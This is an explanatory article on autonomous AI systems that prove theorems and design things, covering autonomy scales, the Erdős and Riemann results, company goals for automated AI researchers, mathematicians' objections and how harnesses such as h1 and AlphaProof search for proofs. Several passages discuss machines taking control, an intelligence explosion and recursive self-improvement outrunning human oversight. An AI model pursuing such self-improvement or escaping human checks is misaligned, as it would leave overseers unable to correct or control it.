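# Autonomous AI in mathematics and engineering as a research goal, and its risks

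## What does it mean for an AI system to prove or design something without humans?

Autonomous AI in mathematics and engineering means AI systems that prove theorems, or design machines, chips, software or organisms, with little or no human contribution. Computers have been used in such work for half a century. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Colour Theorem by reducing it to a finite number of cases and checking them by computer, and in 1996 a program called EQP settled an algebra question that had been open since the 1930s. Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the computer contributed speed but no new ideas to these proofs. By 2026 AI systems were producing proofs whose central ideas came from the systems themselves, and "autonomous" was being used for very different divisions of labour between people and machines.

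An AI system's autonomy is the share of a piece of work that it does without human contribution. Stating that share requires saying what the work consists of.

### The basic terms

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone proposes as true without yet having a proof. Mathematicians often form conjectures from examples, guessing that a property holds in all cases because it holds in every case anyone has tried. A proof is an argument showing that the statement follows from things mathematicians already accept. Most proofs mix ordinary language with symbols and leave small steps to the reader.

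A formal proof states every step. For example, Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for the whole numbers, has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The claim that 1 + 1 = 2 becomes S0 + S0 = SS0. The rule for S turns S0 + S0 into S(S0 + 0), and the rule for 0 turns that into SS0, which proves the claim. A program can check these steps just by comparing symbols. Mathematicians now write most proofs of this kind in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks whether each step follows.

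In engineering, the counterpart to a theorem's statement is the specification, a written account of what a design must do. For a metal bracket, it might give the load, the maximum weight and the space the part must fit into. The verifier is whatever judges a candidate answer. It may be a kernel, a simulator, a test suite, another AI model or a person, and the choice greatly affects how much effort checking takes. A machine can run a program or check a formal theorem with little effort, but as *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) observes, experts must judge whether a result is new, what it explains, or where a physical approximation stops holding.

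Most of these systems use a language model, a program that continues text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Liu writes the model as a function p_θ that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. The program draws one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Training adjusts θ, the numbers inside the function, to improve the predictions.

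A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model together with a harness, meaning all the software around the model. When the model's text contains a request to search the literature or run code, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop lets the agent take many steps towards a goal.

### Five decisions

Any proof or design raises five questions: who chooses the problem, who finds the answer, who checks it, who explains it, and who decides what happens to it afterwards. Liu similarly divides mathematical research into discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application, and notes that the agents in the *Notes* target only problem solving and verification. Liu's list includes application as a stage of the work, and the fifth question adds who has the power to apply a result or withhold it.

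People can hand over any one of the five decisions and keep the others. Announcements usually refer to the decision of finding an answer. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe how Aletheia, a mathematics agent built at Google DeepMind, calculated certain constants in arithmetic geometry, the eigenweights, without human intervention. Mathematicians had raised the question, and Aletheia answered it with techniques from a field unfamiliar to them. The published record shows that a person entered three separate queries, one for each family of cases. A person also wrote the paper. Feng, Trinh and colleagues hold that authorship implies accountability for everything in a paper, including whether it properly credits earlier work, and that only humans can bear this responsibility.

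An AI system can also choose the problem. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with an "autonomous mode" whose only input is a research goal in plain text. One agent surveys catalogues of open problems, picks a problem, checks that it is still open, and writes the task: a specification, a problem statement, a verifier program, a starting solution and at least four test cases with known outcomes. A fresh agent then looks for invalid solutions that the verifier would wrongly accept. At the end, another fresh agent writes the report and explicitly states the limits of its claims.

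That is a good deal of autonomy, since the system does most of the choosing, finding, checking and explaining. A person still sets the goal, and the default goal limits the system's choice to problems where the record to beat is a concrete construction or a numerical value, and where software can confirm any improvement exactly. Deciding what to do with the finished report is a separate matter.

Checking a proof is also separate from explaining it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts with no human authors, about half of them unverified at the time, according to Liu. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it as a Lean formalisation of reportedly 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. A proof in that form gives Lean's kernel everything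 it needs to check the result but explains very little to a human reader. Liu argues that the people who contribute most to human understanding of an AI-assisted proof are those who understand it and help others to understand it. People who solve the problem with the tools come next, and they contribute much more than people who build the tools.

Deciding whether to use a result seems minor in pure mathematics, where use mostly means publishing a theorem or building on it. The decision matters more as the physical consequences grow. Using a design for a chip, a drug or a microbe means making it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, remarks that a false sentence from a language model is undesirable, while a wrong command to laboratory equipment can break the equipment or create a safety hazard.

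### Choosing what is worth proving

Choosing is the hardest of the five to define for a machine, because there are far too many true statements. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, illustrate this with a deliberately trivial procedure. Start with k statements and join every pair with the word "and". Ignoring small factors, this gives k² statements after one round, k⁴ after two, k⁸ after three and k^(2^j) after j rounds. If the original statements are true, all of these are too, but none is interesting, so a system could run the procedure forever without humans and discover nothing.

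An AI system that makes discoveries needs some standard for what is interesting, and Barkeshli and colleagues distinguish kinds of autonomous discovery partly by whose standard the system uses. The system might pursue results that it rates as interesting itself, which would lead to a separate strand of "AI mathematics" that humans may already know or not care about. Or it might, without human help, make discoveries that humans find interesting or important. Barkeshli and colleagues think the world is waiting for this second kind.

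It also matters how much mathematics the system starts with. A system with access to all existing mathematics has to go beyond it to produce anything new. "MathZero", an idea modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, would receive only the foundations of mathematics and have to rediscover the rest. Such a system could be fully autonomous without ever proving a theorem that humans didn't already have, so an accurate press release about it might still mislead most readers into thinking it had discovered new mathematics.

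The same essay offers ten criteria for an agent capable of autonomous discovery. Several concern ordinary competence, such as producing proofs that others can verify, but the harder ones concern taste. The agent should propose new theorems and definitions, select a few as its discoveries, explain why it chose them, and produce a whole research programme. When it runs in a loop that adds its discoveries to its knowledge, it should keep finding new things without limit.

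An AI system might select a definition because it compresses existing work. A program can calculate the compression by rewriting that work using the definition, measuring how much shorter it becomes, and subtracting the length of the definition. Whether this measure tracks what mathematicians value is unsettled, and Barkeshli and colleagues say that how to reward exploration and the invention of concepts remains an open research problem. Their notion of autonomy is very strong, but one of its ten criteria calls for independent validation of the agent's choices, and they include human evaluation among the ways to provide it.

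### The published scales

Several groups have tried to rate autonomy on a scale. Feng and colleagues base theirs on the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving vehicles, but argue that mathematics needs at least two axes.

One axis records where the mathematics came from. H means primarily human work, with AI doing minor or auxiliary tasks such as literature searches and routine proofs. C means a collaboration in which both sides contribute something essential. A means "essentially autonomous" work, in which the AI system produces the core content without essential human intervention. The other axis grades the result regardless of its origin. Level 0 results have negligible novelty and would suit an olympiad or a doctoral exercise. Level 1 results are new but too slight for a research paper, Level 2 results are publishable in a reputable journal, Level 3 results are major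 advances fit for one of the five leading general journals, and Level 4 results are landmarks like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

In March 2026 the team rated none of its own results above Level 2. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal, which would make it Level 3.

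Work can count as A even if a person posed the question, corrected minor inaccuracies and wrote the entire paper. If a conversation with a model leads a mathematician to the key idea but the model supplies no mathematics of its own, the work counts as H, even if it would never have happened without the model.

King's scale covers science generally and measures how far people intervene in the process.

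| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Performs calculations and searches on explicit request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task | Performs one bounded task | Define the task, provide inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: workflow | Combines several tasks; may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
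| 3: closed loop | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model within a fixed question | Specify the objective, available actions and operating boundaries |
| 4: research programme | Formulates subsidiary questions and communicates conclusions within a broad domain | Specify high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems, creates concepts and methods, runs long programmes | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

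King insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. A Level 5 system might produce trivial or incorrect work, and a Level 3 system might make an important discovery.

These scales overlap less than one would expect. The DeepMind letter does not indicate who chose the problem, which is most of what distinguishes King's upper levels from one another. Neither scale grades the checking of a result separately, which other schemes handle better. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five levels, L0 to L4, and separates control of the workflow and execution of tasks from "validation authority", so at L2 an agent can carry out much of the work while people keep the right to verify and accept it. On the five-level scale in *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), the human still "steers, audits" and decides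 what merits publication even at the top level.

The larger omission is who may act on the result. Feng and colleagues assume that humans are responsible for the final paper, which is reasonable for papers but leaves no way to record cases where no human is responsible. King comes closer, because at Levels 3 and 4 people set boundaries in advance, and his proposed architecture for an AI scientist includes a separate "safety and permissions governor". But those boundaries govern what the system does during the research. Anyone worried about harm would also want to know who may release, manufacture or deploy the result, and the level number does not show this. A Level 1 system that optimises a single part could feed its output directly to a production line, while a Level 5 system could be required to submit everything to a committee.

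### One problem on both scales

Erdős Problem 1051, for example, concerns whether the sums of certain rapidly converging series are irrational. Erdős and Ronald Graham published it in 1980. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the DeepMind team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked as open in the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős's problems. People therefore chose the problem, because Erdős and Graham posed it and the DeepMind team decided to work through the list.

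Aletheia found the answer alone, but both Aletheia and people did the checking. Aletheia's internal verifier reduced the 700 problems to 212 candidate answers. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly filtered these. A smaller group of experts then carefully checked those that remained, consulting outsiders when an answer was clearly correct but possibly not new. People also wrote up the result and decided to publish it and develop it further.

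Feng and colleagues rate this solution A1, meaning autonomous and of minor novelty. On King's scale it seems to belong at Level 1, since people defined the task, supplied the statement and interpreted the outcome. One could argue for Level 3, because Aletheia generates, checks and revises in a loop within a fixed question, but King wrote that level with experiments in mind and a single proof fits it awkwardly. Either way, the solution has the highest letter for autonomy on DeepMind's scale but falls well short of the top of King's. The ratings differ because DeepMind's letter covers only the origin of the mathematics, while King's levels cover how much of the whole inquiry ran without people.

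The sequel was rated C2, meaning it was less autonomous than the first paper but more significant. Feng and colleagues record who contributed what, and in which order, in a short table called a "human-AI interaction card". A group of mathematicians stated and proved a generalisation of the result, then asked another Google model, Gemini Deep Think, for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". The model proposed one with non-rigorous reasoning in support. The mathematicians weakened its hypothesis, completed a rigorous proof and found examples showing that the results were the best possible.

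The card records information that the rating omits, especially who asked for what, but it does not change what A1 means for the original solution. If the team had posted Aletheia's correct proof on the day Aletheia produced it, before any mathematician had read it, the rating would still be A1.

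## Is this autonomy a research goal, and why does it excite some researchers and trouble others?

Some of the largest AI companies say this kind of autonomy is a goal, though mostly for research on AI itself. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mathematics, organisations more often describe autonomy as a step towards better tools for people, and mathematicians disagree about how welcome those tools are.

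The goal is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing argued that once machines could think, they would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, extended this argument to machine design. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

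In 2000 the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers made a narrower forecast. He expected a golden age in which computers did the boring parts of research and mathematicians concentrated on deeper ideas, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He doubted that it would last long, because he expected computers to become good enough at proving theorems to transform pure mathematics within a century. In April 2026 a team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote that the golden age was beginning. If so, it may have lasted about six months. By 29 October mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London were nostalgic for early 2026, when people still led the research, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

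### What the organisations want

OpenAI has the most explicit timetable. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company's chief executive had set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that by its own measurements it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as working "under human direction" on clearly specified tasks, some of which would take an experienced person days. The automated researcher would work "under human supervision".

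Someone who directs a system tells it what to do, while a supervisor may only watch and step in when something goes wrong. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions, which would give it the choice of problem as well as the work of solving it. OpenAI states that people currently set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

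Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, lists three aims for the company in *An Alien Mind*. The first is to build an automated AI researcher, use it to work on alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what is right by human standards), and find ways for people to remain part of the process. He thinks keeping people involved is harder than automating the research. He also says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but does not prioritize this because automating AI research and alignment research seems more urgent to him.

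OpenAI's mathematical results therefore come partly from testing systems that it is building for other reasons. In the summer of 2026, it announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It wrote that it wanted to empower scientists and mathematicians with tools, and it pointed to a scheme offering 100,000 of them free access to its best ChatGPT models. Yet it credited the mathematical arguments to its system alone. In its view, people who signed a proof that the system had produced alone would give a false picture of what the system did and of what human intellectual work is. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

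At Google DeepMind, Feng and colleagues began by asking whether AI can autonomously discover and prove new theorems. They regard advanced results without human intervention as a milestone for reliability, but call empowering human mathematicians their "ultimate goal". These aims are compatible, because a mathematician who has to catch a model's mistakes needs to know the subject well and have time to read closely. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if more of its answers were right. On this reasoning, autonomy is a test of whether a tool is reliable enough to help mathematicians. But a system that passes would also work for someone with no mathematician to check its answers, whatever its makers intended.

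In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described AI that comes closer to replacing researchers. He imagined a virtual biologist that designs and runs experiments, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, and he guessed that such systems could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. In mathematics, however, Levent Alpöge presented the company's most famous result, the Riemann proof, as his own work with Claude.

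Some smaller companies were formed to pursue one part of the goal. Harmonic, founded in 2023, says it is building "mathematical superintelligence" and uses Lean to check its system's proofs. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who previously worked on AI chip design at Google, aims to have AI design the chips that later AI systems will run on. This is close to Good's loop.

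Governments are paying for this work too. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)'s Exponentiating Mathematics programme seeks an AI "co-author" for pure mathematicians. China launched the Yau Laboratory Alliance for Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence on 11 October 2026, The Indian Express reports. The alliance brings together eight institutions, aims for a network of more than 1,000 scientists, and plans specialised models that formalise proofs and generate conjectures. Generating conjectures is a way of choosing problems, so these models would do more of mathematicians' work than a proof checker would.

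None of these organisations says that it wants people out of all five decisions, but they differ over what people should still do. An AI co-author still needs a human author, who can choose the question and judge the answer. A supervised automated researcher could leave people with little beyond deciding whether to stop it and what to do with its results. By DeepMind's reasoning, a tool is better if it can also do the whole job alone, so calling a system a "tool" doesn't distinguish a co-author from an automated researcher.

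### The reasons for wanting it

Speed is the most obvious attraction. The Decoder reports that Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, used GPT-5.5 Pro to do routine work in a day that would previously have taken him weeks. The 722 manuscripts released in October dealt with 372 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

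Those figures slightly overstate the system's performance. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems posed. The three-hour average appears to cover only the problems with results. If each failure cost as much as each success, a result would actually cost about eleven times as much, which would still be low compared with a researcher's salary.

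A more serious limit is that finding a proof is only part of mathematical work. If it takes a share p of the total effort and AI reduces that share to nothing, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). That means twice as fast if finding proofs was half the effort, and four times as fast if it was three quarters. People still have to check and understand the results, which is harder when hundreds of papers arrive at once. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed responses from mathematicians in the days after OpenAI's release. In it, Henry Wilton, who counted at least thirteen problems on OpenAI's list that he cares about a lot, predicted that checking and digesting the proofs would take months of work.

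OpenAI expects something similar in its own laboratories, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. One way around this limit is to let AI do the checking and understanding as well. That is the natural next step for someone who mainly wants results, but for many mathematicians it would mean giving up the part of mathematics they most want to keep.

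Another attraction is the hope of cures and new technology. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) makes the typical argument that AI that handles complex mathematics could accelerate discoveries in medicine, engineering and other fields that depend on it. October's results do not yet provide an example. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he mentions a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n data points, and the new one takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, the new method saves less than one step out of about thirty billion, assuming the two methods' constant factors are equal.

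Aaronson still thinks that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics progresses. He has no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they could do new things with them, some of practical value. The history of mathematics makes that a reasonable expectation, and results from earlier in the year support part of it. Within a week of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, people had adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on the disproof. But all of these results are in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Aaronson's argument also relies on people understanding the proofs, which he gives as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless one is happy for AI to do the understanding and applying too.

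The physicist Edward Witten made a similar distinction after an OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, he calls the proof a very important milestone but thinks it is unlikely to change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments accurately.

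Mathematics also offers progress that a machine can check. Nobody has to trust the company or the model if a proof checker's kernel accepts the proof and the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Writing such proofs used to be very laborious. Thomas Hales estimated that formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Indian Express reports both figures and notes that Claude was translating a simplified version of a known proof.

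The October release only partly delivered this advantage. OpenAI had formalised 300 of its 719 remaining results, or about 42%. It had withdrawn three manuscripts the day after release because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics, and note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Machine checking worked better for the Riemann proof, which Alpöge published in Lean on a Friday. By Saturday, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Machine checking is a strong reason for confidence in a result once someone has formalised it and compared the formal statement with the original question.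 On 10 October, few of OpenAI's papers, if any, met both conditions.

Many people are excited simply because they have wanted to know the answers for years. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had regarded the "quasi-Riemann" result, a partial form of the Riemann hypothesis, as complete science fiction. Xiaolei Wu opened the group theory section and found almost all the major open problems in his field. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. He called the solutions deeply creative. In Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says a human would have received "an instant Fields Medal" for one of the proofs.

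How well a proof satisfies curiosity depends on what people wanted to know. Few mathematicians doubted the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero and therefore how the prime numbers are distributed. They wanted to know why it is true. Understanding AI reports that the proof's length and roughness had made it impossible to tell whether it contained new ideas useful elsewhere.

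Competition can motivate even researchers who are not enthusiastic about this autonomy. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves AI because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he does not mean that greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice for the research community. His position is consistent but worrying. If every company reasons this way, each has to go faster because the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Countries can reason this way too. The Indian Express notes that the Fields Medallist Shing-Tung Yau, at the launch of the alliance named after him, warned that China was falling behind the United States in applying AI to frontier science.

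Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence. Other people will build dangerous AI systems, he argues, and only powerful aligned AI will be able to secure computer systems and invent new protective measures in time. An automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. But both uses require a system that people can trust before it has done the work of making such systems trustworthy. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace and that it does not yet know how to get all the way to aligned self-improving AI. The argument is good for research that people can still check, and gets weaker as the research becomes too hard for them to check.

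### What troubles mathematicians

Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at UCLA, has used AI in his own work for years. In June 2026 IEEE Spectrum described his hope for "big mathematics", large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical drudgery (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release, he told an audience at Caltech that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics.

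According to the Indian Express, Tao argues that mathematicians use open problems to guide their exploration, and that what they learn from failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution. A machine that goes straight to the solution may leave those ideas undiscovered. His objection applies even if all the proofs are correct.

Whether he is right depends on what people do once they have the answer. If they lose interest in the problem, they never take the detours. The unit distance conjecture is an encouraging case, since a machine's solution gave people a new technique and they quickly used it. But many people studied that one result at once, and nobody yet knows whether 372 sets of results in a single day will get the same attention. Mathematicians also had little chance to choose which problems they wanted to keep exploring.

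Gowers's main worry, The Decoder reports, is that fewer people will spend years acquiring deep expertise, so that within a decade or two the mathematical literature could expand enormously with no human community left that truly understands it. GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He was glad to see the problems solved, but wrote that it was not particularly pleasant "to have the rug pulled out from under my feet".

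Five physicists assessed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the right problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language, which nobody had published by the time of Mint's report. The physicists had good grounds for believing the theorem, but other mathematicians had no readable proof to learn from. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, thinks the value of a proof lies largely in the intuition and techniques it offers to others. She also objects to companies giving researchers large numbers of unverified proofs to check without pay.

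Careers are a more immediate concern. Henry Bradford wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he worried most about the next generation, because learning enough to contribute to mathematics takes years of effort and bright young people may no longer have the incentive. Nicholas Williams thought that human understanding must remain the goal and that mathematicians also have to decide which conjectures are good. He was still sad that the era when solving problems distinguished a mathematician was ending. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, of the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, warned that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model working at the level of a Fields Medallist becomes available for $100 a month.

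These are predictions, and the first results appeared too recently for anyone to know how many students will leave. But Tao's and Gowers's fears could come true together, because people learn to judge hard mathematics largely by doing it. If AI takes over the problems students used to practise on, fewer people may later be able to tell whether its harder results make sense.

Some mathematicians object mainly to how OpenAI behaved. Wilton called open problems a resource that the mathematical community had built over decades or centuries, and accused the company of washing away that community's structures for financial gain. He complained that OpenAI named no authors, did not submit the papers to journals, and had not disclosed how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. The last complaint is partly mistaken, because OpenAI published how many problems it had attempted. It published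 less about its methods, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, in a statement that Tao shared, asked researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI and described the release as a show of power rather than scholarship. The statement's claim that mathematicians had not asked for this work drew a lot of mockery. Aaronson compared it to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that anyone needs permission to prove a theorem, but a weaker one to Wilton's complaint, since Ramanujan did not release several hundred papers at once or run a company that profits from attention to its product. Aaronson still wants mathematicians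 to press AI companies to behave better, above all on the pace of AI development.

OpenAI has responded to some of these concerns. It consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, promised better exposition and citations, and said it would fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. Hindustan Times reports that three weeks after the release, mathematicians at the Royal Society still felt that AI companies were not keeping their promises of openness.

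### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning

Omni's *AI-chefen* reports divided reactions to November's announcement of the Riemann proof. James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, called the proof a historic milestone. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found Alpöge's four-page account messy and thought he should have explained the proof better before releasing it. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, was thrilled and took the result as a sign that superintelligence was close.

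Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, came to a similar conclusion about the technology and was alarmed. In a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reasons that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. He also anticipates the objection that AI solves whichever famous problems happen to suit it. He replies that people had named the Riemann hypothesis beforehand, more often than any other problem, as the one whose solution would be a warning sign.

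That reply has some force, since a prediction made in advance is harder to explain away. The proof also came much sooner than expected. Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone, including AI, would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. But the prediction was about a theorem, and applying the inference to AI research requires separate evidence. Understanding AI points out that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and an AI able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. AI research lies somewhere between the two. Much of it is code that a test can score, but it also involves deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing power and interpreting ambiguous results. Yudkowsky's inference is strongest for the work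 that tests can score.

A person also took part in the proof, so it is weaker evidence about AI systems working alone than OpenAI's October papers. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a rival proof of about 900 pages, which other mathematicians were still examining. If his proof holds up, mathematicians may have been closer to solving the problem without AI than most people thought.

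### How common are these attitudes?

The best broad evidence of what most researchers think, rather than just the loudest, is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. It found that researchers and the public differed over AI's potential benefits but agreed surprisingly well about its risks. Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, meaning harm on the scale of human extinction.

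A colleague on the project gives the breakdown of 3,718 answers, which she sorted by hand. In Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the most frequent worries are these, together with those closest to autonomy:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
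| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |
| Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Lack of human oversight in decisions | 1.9% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

Worries about control, existential risk, superintelligent systems, oversight and loss of agency add up to about 12%. The real share is probably a little lower, because the percentages in the full table total well over 100, which implies that some answers were counted under several headings. So at most about one in eight AI researchers put one of these worries first.

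That is a small minority, but the question asked for a single greatest worry. A researcher who thinks catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance might still answer "misinformation", because it is already happening. Karanam also read the answers over the summer of 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026 and before OpenAI announced its targets for automated research. The answers show how rarely AI researchers put loss of control first at that time, but not how many support or oppose automating research.

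The evidence about mathematicians is even thinner. The website Proofs and Prompts asked for gut feelings and heard only from people who chose to write in. Neither their comments nor the London survey measures what share of mathematicians want AI to work without them, or how many engineers would welcome autonomous AI in design. More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which calls for transparency about AI and continued human responsibility for results. But the signature count leaves out everyone who disagrees and some who agree, such as Gowers, who broadly supports the declaration but has not signed it.

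## How do these systems find proofs and designs on their own?

In nearly all of these systems, a model proposes a proof or a design, a verifier tests it, and the harness passes the result back to the model, which revises its attempt. The loop stops when the verifier accepts an attempt or the budget runs out.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple form of the loop, a harness from Meta in which a language model edits a file of Lean code. After every edit, Lean returns the errors and a list of what remains to be proved. When the model submits the file, a separate program compares it with the original theorem and rejects it if it contains unfinished steps or extra assumptions. A language model then condenses the transcript into a summary of verified progress, failed ideas and useful lemmas, and the next round starts from the current file and that summary. Some successful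 attempts repeated this cycle for many hours, up to 95 in one case.

The harness matters partly because models tend to stop too early. Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, solved 63 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. It solved 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools, and the same model inside h1 solved 83. Claude Code can stop without submitting its proof for checking or after a proof is rejected, whereas h1 automatically starts another round. Its instructions also tell the model not to give up just because a problem is unsolved.

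Other systems use the same loop but differ in what they propose and how they check it.

### AlphaProof: searching inside Lean

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, builds a proof one step at a time. People using Lean write most proofs with "tactics", which are commands that move a proof forward. For example, if the goal is to prove "P and Q", one tactic splits it into two goals, P and Q. The system can try many tactics at each point, so the possible proofs form a branching tree. It needs only one tactic that works at each point, but after a split it has to prove every part.

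AlphaProof searches this tree with the help of a neural network (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The network takes the current state of the proof and produces a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how hard the rest will be. The search then concentrates on the branches that look easiest to finish.

AlphaProof's network learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it so that behaviour that earned a high score becomes more likely. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs generally score better. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, though, only the longest branch counts. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into parts that need 2 and 9 more steps, and another splits it into parts that need 6 and 6. Counting the split itself, the first proof is shorter, at 12 steps against 13, but it scores −10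 against −7. This scoring favours breaking problems into parts of similar difficulty.

Learning this way takes a huge number of problems, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many translations could be wrong without spoiling the training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. Lean checked every attempt, and DeepMind trained the network on the results. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

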